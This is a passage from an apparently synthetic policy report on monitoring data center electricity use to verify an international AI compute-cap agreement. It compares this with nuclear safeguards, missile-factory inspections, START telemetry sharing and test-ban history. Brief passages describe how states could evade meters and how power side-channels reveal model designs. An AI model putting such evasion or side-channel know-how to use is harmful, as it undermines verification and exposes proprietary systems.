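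Getting an inspection approved may be the hardest step. The MIRI draft requires consensus in its Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. *Article X* of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority of the council. Both versions let the inspected state help choose the inspectors, and both limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country unless the council changes the number.

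Because of that limit, states cannot treat every odd reading as grounds for an inspection. Power monitoring alone might raise about one false alarm a week across the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data, most of which are in the United States. *A system overview* also warns of the political risk of acting on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons.

If China or the United States vetoed the inspection, the technical body could still order the hall's chips switched off because it could not verify their use, but either state could veto that order too. The other state could then impose sanctions. As a last resort, the MIRI draft permits sabotage or military strikes against chips where there is "credible evidence" of prohibited development. An unexplained 55 megawatts in a closed hall might persuade a government that already suspected cheating. Other governments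 would probably want evidence of the chips themselves, such as photographs or serial numbers from the racks.

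## What do nuclear safeguards and arms control show about monitoring declared sites?

Inspectors have not yet metered a rival state's data center, but they have monitored nuclear reactors and missile factories under similar conditions. The nearest precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. At some reactors, the agency measures power output to work out how much plutonium the operators could have made.

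### Inferring plutonium from a reactor's heat

Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. In 2018, the IAEA applied safeguards at around 150 facilities with research reactors, according to its *Verifying the Research*. When uranium atoms in the fuel split, they release heat and neutrons, and some of the neutrons turn other uranium atoms into plutonium. The more heat a reactor has produced, the more plutonium it could have made.

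The IAEA's instrument, the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, measures the flow of cooling water and its temperature. The calculation is

power = water per second × heat needed to warm the water by one degree × rise in temperature

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules. If 950 kilograms pass through the reactor each second and warm by 10 degrees, the reactor is producing about 40 megawatts of heat.

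Adding up a reactor's power over time gives the energy it has produced, usually in megawatt-days. *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* (Milan) quotes a rule of thumb from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak that a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. A 40-megawatt reactor running all year would therefore make about 15 kilograms. *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2014) gives a lower figure of 10 kilograms for Iran's planned reactor of that size at Arak, or 3.9 if it used slightly enriched fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. If the monitor showed that a 40-megawatt reactor had run for only 60 days, it could have made about 2.4 kilograms at most.

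The IAEA uses such estimates to decide how often to visit. It has concentrated on reactors above 25 megawatts, according to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016). *Unreported plutonium production large research reactors* cites a study that estimated a reactor would need at least 40 megawatts of power to secretly make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year.

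Small sensor errors matter because the power reading depends on a small difference between two temperatures. If the water warms by 10 degrees and one sensor is wrong by one degree, the reading is wrong by 10%. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) describes how operators at an American research reactor guard against such errors by measuring the coolant temperature with two different types of sensor. An error of 10% would be unacceptable for billing, but at the Arak reactor it would correspond to only 1 kilogram of plutonium a year.

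| | Research reactor | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| What the instrument measures | Heat carried away by the coolant | Electricity supplied |
| Error of the instrument | 10% if one sensor is wrong by one degree | 0.2–0.5% |
| Conversion | 0.27–1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day | 0.36–9 × 10^24 FLOP per gigawatt-hour |
| Highest conversion rate divided by lowest | About 4 | About 25 |

A data center's electricity meter would be far more accurate than a reactor power monitor with a 10% error, but converting its readings into computation is far less certain than converting reactor power into plutonium production. Physics determines most of the reactor conversion. According to figures in *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), the energy released when an atom splits varies by only about 5% among the four main isotopes in reactor fuel. The plutonium yield depends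 more on the type of fuel, which inspectors can examine. A data center's operator can use software to change the number of operations per joule without changing how the chips look.

The reactor threshold is also easier to use than the data center equivalent. Many research reactors are too small to make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year, so inspectors can give them less attention. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent limit for a data center was between 630 kilowatts and 3.4 megawatts, and the largest AI sites use hundreds of times as much.

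Even a reactor's power record has large gaps. Christensen and colleagues point out that it can show the total plutonium produced, but not whether the plutonium is still in the core. It also cannot rule out small violations. Between 1991 and 2010, the IAEA reported six states to the United Nations Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements. Reid and colleagues write that many of these cases involved misuse of research reactors, including secretly irradiating uranium for laboratory experiments in extracting plutonium. Inspectors often found out long afterwards. The power records would probably have looked normal because the experiments needed so little material.

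If a reactor's power record is missing, inspectors can partly reconstruct it. Neutrons gradually change the impurities in a reactor's structure, so a laboratory can estimate the reactor's total past output from small samples of that structure. Inspectors can also place pieces of hafnium in the core to record neutron exposure. Reid and colleagues describe these methods as costly. Data centers have no equivalent, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. After the operator wipes the chip's memory, the remaining evidence is logs and copies of the data or the model, which the operator may also control.

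*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* reports that the IAEA did not use power monitors at ordinary nuclear power stations because they were intrusive, expensive and hard to maintain, and added little to cameras and seals. It relied on the operators' own power figures. Most power reactors stay closed for about a year at a time, so inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and seal the reactor. Research reactors are harder to seal because their staff often move fuel and experiments in and out. A switched-off data center hall is like a sealed power reactor, and a working hall is more like a research reactor. But electricity meters are cheaper and easier to install than sensors in a reactor's cooling loop, so the IAEA's objection to power monitors applies less to them.

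### Accounting for material that inspectors cannot count

Inspectors can't count plutonium as separate items when a plant handles it as a powder or liquid. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that checking declared plants of this kind remains the foundation of safeguards, despite the attention paid to hidden plants. It reasons that the large flows of plutonium through declared plants would tempt anyone who wanted a small secret stockpile.

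For each plant, inspectors calculate a balance over a set period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 990. It should end with 110 kilograms, but it measures 104, a shortfall of 6. If measurement errors typically add up to 10 kilograms, about 1% of what passed through the plant, that shortfall is not evidence of theft.

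If the inspectorate set an alarm at 16 kilograms of apparent loss, the alarm would go off in about one year in twenty even if nothing had been stolen. If someone stole 8 kilograms, it would go off only about one time in five. The theft would have to reach 33 kilograms for a 95% chance of detection.

The IAEA judges whether its measurements are good enough against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. It also sets deadlines for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

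| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. In the example, about 83 kilograms pass through the plant each month, so a 1% error is less than a kilogram and a theft of 8 kilograms would be obvious. A thief could instead take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is within the error, and have 8 kilograms after a year. If the instruments always erred in the same direction, adding the months together would not help. The IAEA therefore combines several methods, according to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Inspectors count containers to find missing ones and use instruments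 accurate to a few percent to find partly emptied ones. To detect small losses over a long period, they send samples to laboratories, which are typically accurate to within 1%.

The energy balance at a data center has the same form, and negotiators could use the compute cap as the significant quantity. They would also have to choose a deadline for detection. A site with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the IAEA's goal of one month would be slightly too slow. The same site could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so the IAEA's goal would be useless for a cap at that level. A state that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, but a developer can use or copy a model soon after training ends.

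States could adapt an older IAEA rule to decide which gaps in a data center's energy balance matter. Under the safeguards system of 1965–68, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state had to report missing material promptly if the amount exceeded the normal losses that the IAEA had accepted for that plant. States could agree on a similar figure for each data center after a trial period. The same system barred inspectors from directing a plant's staff to carry out any particular operation. Under a similar rule, an inspector could not order a data center to run every chip at full power to test the register.

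The comparison fails in one important respect, because forbidden computation doesn't remove any material from a declared site. Plutonium that disappears from the balance still exists, and inspectors may find it years later. If an operator runs forbidden training on declared chips, every megawatt-hour still appears in the balance, so inspectors have no gap to investigate.

### Cameras, sensors and seals

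The IAEA has long kept its own equipment at sites run by others. In 2009, it had 1,133 video cameras in place. That year its staff also removed and checked 19,662 seals and carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities.

A typical unattended system is a tamper-indicating cabinet containing a computer, a unit that collects data from the sensors, and a battery for short power cuts. Before sending a system to a site, the IAEA tests it for at least 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits. Where material is difficult to reach, inspectors often use two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that no single fault or trick could defeat together. An inspectorate could do the same for the breakers of a data center hall that is supposed to be off.

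Several of the IAEA's devices would suit data centers with little change:

- A monitor at some uranium enrichment plants tells inspectors whether it can confirm that the uranium is low-enriched. Twice a day, it sends a report on its own condition and any alarms. A voltage sensor on a disconnected feeder could send the same kind of message.
- A laser scanner compares a room with an earlier scan to within millimetres, which could expose a new wall or cable.
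- The temperature and flow sensors in the reactor power monitor could measure the heat leaving a liquid-cooled hall, as a check on the electricity meters.

At one plutonium plant, inspectors and the operator share a network of 142 neutron detectors. The operator owns the network, which has measures to show that the data are genuine. This is a precedent for metering data centers with a utility's existing transformers instead of installing new ones.

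According to the IAEA, cameras are most effective in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for removing nuclear material. They would work well in a disconnected hall, where nobody should be moving servers. In a working hall, technicians replace parts all the time, so a camera would record many innocent movements that look like theft.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that research reactors use a "mailbox", as enrichment plants already do. Each day, the operator would enter the next day's plans and the previous day's work into a system that only the IAEA can read. The operator could not change the entries later, and inspectors could arrive unannounced to check them. A data center could declare its workloads in the same way, which would commit its operators to an explanation before they knew which power readings the inspectorate would question. Checking the declarations would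 be harder than at a reactor, where an inspector can look for an undeclared experiment, because an inspector cannot see what a row of servers is computing.

### When North Korea removed the seals

This equipment works only as long as the state leaves it alone. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and put about 8,000 used fuel rods into storage. The IAEA monitored the site with seals and cameras. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor in early 2003.

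Other states could still infer a good deal. They had warning from the removal of the equipment before the reactor had made any new plutonium. Satellites could show whether the reactor was running, and Christensen and colleagues note that infrared images can roughly indicate a reactor's power. By the rule of thumb, a reactor running at 25 megawatts could make no more than about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year. But outsiders could not directly see how much plutonium North Korea had extracted from the stored rods or where it had taken it.

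North Korea intermittently refused access to inspectors between 1992 and 1994, and twenty years later nobody had settled how much plutonium it made before then. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through walls almost unhindered and carry information about the fuel. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) calculated in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* that antineutrino detectors outside the reactor building, even with the limited access that inspectors had, would have shown with very high confidence whether North Korea had secretly replaced the reactor's fuel in 1989.

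If a state removed the meters from a declared data center, its rivals would get the same early warning. Infrared images of the cooling equipment could show that the site was running and roughly how much power it used, but a distant observer would have no signal like antineutrinos to reveal what the chips were doing. The rivals would also have less time to respond. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years after it removed the seals, whereas a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

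### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. To make sure no SS-20s left the factory, American inspectors lived beside it from 1988 to 2001. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed missile canisters, and they could look inside up to eight canisters a year. They could patrol the fence but not enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah.

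The monitoring at Votkinsk shows that a state can let rivals watch one of its most sensitive sites continuously for 13 years without showing them how it builds its missiles. Monitoring the gates of data centers could similarly help keep declared chips in place. An eight-chip H100 server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so guards at a gate would probably notice someone removing 5,000 chips in 625 servers. Unlike missiles, though, chips are small enough for a technician to carry out one at a time, which guards would be less likely to notice.

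Permanent inspectors are also expensive. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 at each gate. Stationing 30 at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data would take 2,880 people, which is one reason to rely on meters and cameras where they are good enough.

The larger difference is in what the agreement forbids. The Soviet Union could not deploy an SS-20 built at Votkinsk without taking it through the gate, so the Americans did not need to know what happened inside. Data center operators can use a forbidden model without moving it. If they want to move it, a model the size of Llama 3.1 (about 810 gigabytes) would fit on a single drive or pass through an optical fibre. An electricity meter measures how much electricity goes into a data center, but not what it is used for. Weighing the metal delivered to Votkinsk would have had the same limit, because the factory could have made either missile from it.

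### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side needed some right to inspect suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley emphasises that neither came from a technical expert. The two countries also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

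A simple calculation suggests why sensor quality matters as much as the number of inspections. Suppose 100 seismic events a year might be nuclear tests, and one of them is. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If better seismometers narrowed the list to ten events, including the test, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%, so three inspections with the better instruments would be more likely to find the test than seven without them.

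Under an AI agreement, power readings could likewise help inspectors choose where to use a limited number of challenge inspections, such as the 20 a year per country in the MIRI draft. Unlike the seismologists of 1963, inspectors at a declared data center could resolve many alarms with sub-meters and chip checks before anyone requested a challenge inspection.

Arriving late would be a bigger problem for data center inspectors than for nuclear test inspectors. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive debris, so inspectors could drill for evidence weeks later. Inspectors who reached a data center weeks after a training run might find only idle chips.

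In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, and both continued testing underground until the early 1990s. States negotiating over AI could make a similar choice if they relied mainly on meters, agreeing to shut down particular data center halls without restricting what the remaining chips do. Developers could then continue training in the halls that stayed open.

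Daley applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop them. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on AI capabilities but still useful, because it would reduce the risk of surprise. Data centers and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require operators to log how they use them.

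Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer monitoring gives a state more confidence in its rival's compliance but exposes more of the rival's secrets. If the states limit what monitors reveal, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more monitoring. Better data analysis does not remove this conflict, because it makes both violations and secrets easier to detect. The same conflict applies to power readings. A meter that takes several readings a second detects disguised training better than one that takes a reading every 15 minutes, but it also records more about the permitted work.

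Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, so minor cheating would not have changed the balance. If a lead in AI could give one state a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. Its rival, fearing that a single hidden training run could be decisive, might consider any number of inspections inadequate.

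## What would the readings reveal, and would states accept that?

Power readings that help show a state is complying also show its rival how much computing capacity it has and when that capacity grows. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. For metering, the seriousness of this conflict depends mainly on how often the meter is read and how many chips it covers.

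### What a rival could learn

| Readings | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Yearly energy for the whole site | The site's rough size and how busy it was on average |
| Hourly power for the whole site | New equipment starting up, outages, the daily pattern of customer demand, perhaps when a large training run begins and ends |
| Several readings a second for the whole site | The rhythm of a training run and some hardware faults |
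| Second-by-second power for each rack | The generation of chips, which racks work together, which have failed |
| Thousands of readings a second from a single chip | The type of model and some details of its design |

China would learn little from a yearly total about most large American sites, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their capacity. The United States would learn more about Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute about 1.1 million of the rest to China but not to a particular company.

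Hourly readings reveal more about the kind of work a data center is doing. Demand for inference rises and falls with users' activity during the day, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a report on data center transparency. By contrast, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI causes, describes training as running thousands of chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months.

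Suppose the load of a 200-megawatt site rises and falls with its customers' daily use for months, then stays flat at full power for 60 days. The site uses 288 gigawatt-hours in those 60 days. If the register lists GB200s, a rival could estimate that they performed around 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, or about twice that in 8-bit. The inspectorate could not treat this as proof of training, because other work can also keep chips busy around the clock. But readings too ambiguous to establish a violation could still help a rival's intelligence analysts guess that a new model is coming and how large it is.

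With a few readings a second, a rival could also see the cycle of a conventional training run. Kimpson and colleagues note that the cycle's speed depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, how the operator divides the work, the network and the chips. A rival could not work out all of these from one frequency, but it might notice when the operator changed one of them. It might also learn how reliable the cluster is, since overheating chips and congested network links can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

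Rack meters would help identify the equipment. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks draw 190–230 kilowatts according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, compared with about 137 kilowatts for the GB200 racks at Colossus 2. Revealing the equipment would not matter much under an agreement like MIRI's, because the chip register would already list the type of chip.

The most revealing measurements come from individual chips. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that identified families and variants of AI models from rapid power readings of GPUs. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature to infer details of a model's internal structure, including its layers and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). They needed only an ordinary user's access to the machine. These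 results are a reason for caution about sensors on single chips, like Gargiulo and Kulp's coil. They don't show that anyone could do the same from a rack or site meter, which measures the combined power of many chips.

### What sites already report

The European Union already requires large data centers to report their energy use each year. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation of 2024, this applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 390 H100s. The reported figures include the site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment. The rules exempt sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and the public sees only figures combined across sites.

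The United States had no standard, mandatory reporting of this kind in mid-2026, according to Maksimov. An operator tells the utility its peak demand when it applies for a grid connection, but this does not show how the load will behave. Most of the largest companies publish a single company-wide electricity figure, so Amazon's figure could combine data centers with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

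Pressure for better data is growing for reasons unrelated to arms control. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about data centers. Its first instruction to the industry was to collect detailed information about these loads. Maksimov recommends that Congress require reporting, with separate figures for training and inference.

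A rival state would not trust this data on its own, because operators measure their own consumption and report it to their own governments. Under an international agreement, the government might be helping the operator cheat. The European figures are also yearly totals, which would not reveal a small forbidden run.

Existing records could still be a useful start. Utilities keep years of billing data, and data from before negotiations began would be hard to falsify consistently. If a state declared that a site had always been half empty, old bills showing a full load would contradict the claim. Operators who already send energy figures to a regulator would also find it harder to argue that a yearly total is a vital secret.

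### Compared with showing the code

Other verification methods expose far more. Under Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would see the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the state would have to provide copies of the model, including the finished version, on request. Checking declared work by re-running it requires much the same material. A rival that obtained this material could use the model immediately or copy the methods.

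A power log contains very little information by comparison. Ten readings a second, at four bytes each, come to about 3.5 megabytes a day, while Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes. Hostile software inside the data center might try to transmit the model by varying the power draw, but even if it could use every bit of the log, sending one copy would take more than 600 years. Ideas would be easier to leak, because a description of a better training method might fit in a few kilobytes, which the software could send in minutes. An operator worried about this could insist on less frequent or rounded readings.

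Meters reveal little, which is the main argument for using them as an early step. States could install them before they trusted each other enough to share code, and before anyone had built computers that both sides trusted to re-run it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has historically been crucial for verification, and protecting trade secrets somewhat less important. Metering carries little risk of either kind of leak. But an early agreement that relied on meters would need rules that meters can check, such as keeping particular halls switched off. If the agreement banned training but allowed inference, the inspected state would give up some information and the inspectorate would still not know whether the state was complying.

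### Ways to reveal less

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to release only totals. A monthly energy figure would hide outages and the start of training runs but would still be enough to check a limit on a site's yearly energy use. But it would not reveal a small forbidden run. A site that averages 700 megawatts uses 504 gigawatt-hours in a month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s would account for about 0.2% of that.

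States could instead release detailed readings after a delay. Even a day's delay would prevent an attacker from using the log to see whether a site was currently running. A 50-day delay would also make the readings less useful to commercial rivals, but 100,000 H100s need only 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. The inspectorate would then find evidence of a violation only after the model had been trained, when it could punish the state but not stop the run.

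A third option is to analyse the readings on site. A sealed computer beside the meter would check the readings for signs of training, or for any power on a disconnected feeder, and send out only an alarm or an all-clear. This would reveal almost nothing about ordinary work, but both states would have to trust the computer as well as the meter. The inspected state would also have examined the software, so it could experiment on its own copy until it found a way to avoid detection. Without access to the data, the inspectorate could not reanalyse old readings with a better method or tell a false alarm from a real one.

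Sealed records address this last problem. The operator keeps the detailed log and hands over only hashes. When an alarm goes off, inspectors open the records for the hours around it and leave the rest sealed. A state could refuse to open them, but the agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a lack of cooperation can be grounds for presuming a serious violation.

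Inspectors could also open the readings for some hours chosen at random. If they opened 1% of the hours, they would almost certainly see at least one hour of a 29-day run, but would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of a seven-hour run. The method therefore suits a cap of 10^26 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

### How rivals shared missile-test data

In the START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share sensitive measurements from missile flight tests. The treaty required each side to broadcast these measurements, known as telemetry, from the missile without encryption, with limited exceptions, and to hand over recordings, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The data helped the other side work out how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

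FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains how the exchange worked in the original text:

1. Within 120 days of signing the treaty, each side had to demonstrate its tapes and the equipment for playing them.
2. After each flight test, it had 50 days to deliver the recordings, a profile of the missile's acceleration, and an explanation of the data format.
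3. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to complain, and the other side then had 30 days to explain the fault or supply a better copy.

The explanation of the format matters because a recording is useless to someone who doesn't know what each number measures. To interpret a power log, the inspectorate would likewise need to know which feeder each reading came from, when the battery was charging and which halls were under repair.

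The two sides also agreed on what to keep secret. They did not have to explain data broadcast from the re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. They could encrypt some data on up to two tests a year of one existing type of missile. An annex, the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, prohibited either side from publishing the other's data without agreement, though officials who needed it for their work on the treaty could see it.

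START therefore shows that rivals can define in advance which measurements to share, when, and with whom, but such an arrangement can become less acceptable over time. During negotiations for its successor, New START, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the dispute delayed the agreement. The final treaty reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year. Its text, published by the US Department of Defense, also excludes telemetry from re-entry vehicles.

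Missile tests are also easier to cover than data centers because they are separate events with a clear end, while a data center runs all the time. And a missile's acceleration is directly related to how much it can carry, which START limited, but a chip's power use is only loosely related to how much it computes.

The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argues that verification measures must be justified by the limits in the treaty. It accepts that verification often helps states collect security information, but says this is not a legitimate reason to include a measure. By this standard, an agreement that capped a data center's total capacity could require readings of its peak power, but not ten readings a second from every rack.

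### Objections from governments and companies

The MIRI draft acknowledges that military and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. Some of their sites would exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents even if they did no AI work. The draft would apply lighter rules to sensitive sites, but its commentary warns that unequal rules could make the agreement less viable if states saw them as unfair. A state could also call an ordinary AI site military to get the lighter rules.

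The inspectorate could limit this abuse by setting a power limit on the lighter treatment. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it could accept only a meter at sites that stay below the two-year average of 630 kilowatts, provided the state could not link them to other sites. Larger sensitive sites would need other checks. States could also avoid some of these disputes by following the advice in *Verification for International AI Governance* to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

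Governments might also fear that the data would help an attacker. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Satellite images already show a large site's location and rough size, but inspectors would also learn which transformers feed which halls, and live readings would show an attacker whether a strike had worked. Delaying the readings and keeping wiring diagrams on site would reduce both risks.

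These measures would not entirely remove the fear of attack, because the MIRI draft permits attacks on chips as a last resort. Its commentary lists as an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered in declared sites. A government might accept the meter but still object to making its data centers easier to attack.

Some states would see foreign monitoring as a loss of sovereignty. The MIRI draft points out that continuous monitoring of private companies is already common in the United States, where two government inspectors are based at each commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the US government, so the American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile factories are a better precedent.

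China has also allowed intrusive international inspections of its chemical industry since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Verification may be harder to agree on for AI, because the Chinese and American governments both see it as a race. Baker and colleagues report that China appeared to back away from stricter AI safety rules amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". American legislators worried about losing ground to China. These concerns were about domestic regulation rather than foreign meters, but each government would probably also want to know that monitoring did not slow its own permitted work.

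Hourly readings could reveal a company's falling demand, a failed expansion or the timing of a new product. The MIRI draft would require its technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give all its data to the American and Chinese governments. A ban on publishing the data, like the one in START, would not stop a government from quietly passing another country's readings to its own companies. This is another reason to send only alarms, rather than readings, where possible.

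Identical rules can also affect states unequally. The Arms Control Association expected Moscow to see New START's verification burden as unequal, even though the obligations were reciprocal. Under an AI agreement, the United States would have more large data centers to open to metering, while China would reveal more that outsiders don't already know. Negotiators could trade one burden against the other, but neither state could easily measure what it was giving up.

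### What metering might cost

The meters would probably cost little compared with the chips. If we assume, roughly, that each rack meter costs $5,000 including its enclosure and installation, the 4,600 meters at a one-gigawatt site would cost $23 million. Filling the same site with H100s would cost about $21 billion at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use. Verification with features built into the chips might require replacing existing chips, and they calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

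Lost computing could cost more than the equipment. Switching off a 50-megawatt hall for a day to install a feeder meter would idle about 36,000 H100s, worth $1.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Doing this once in each of twenty halls would cost about $34 million, so operators would have good reason to install the meters during planned maintenance or construction. Thirty permanent inspectors, at an assumed $300,000 each, would add $9 million a year per site.

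Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the coalition's regular budget. The only members at first would be the United States and China, so these two states would also pay for the central work of monitoring everyone else.
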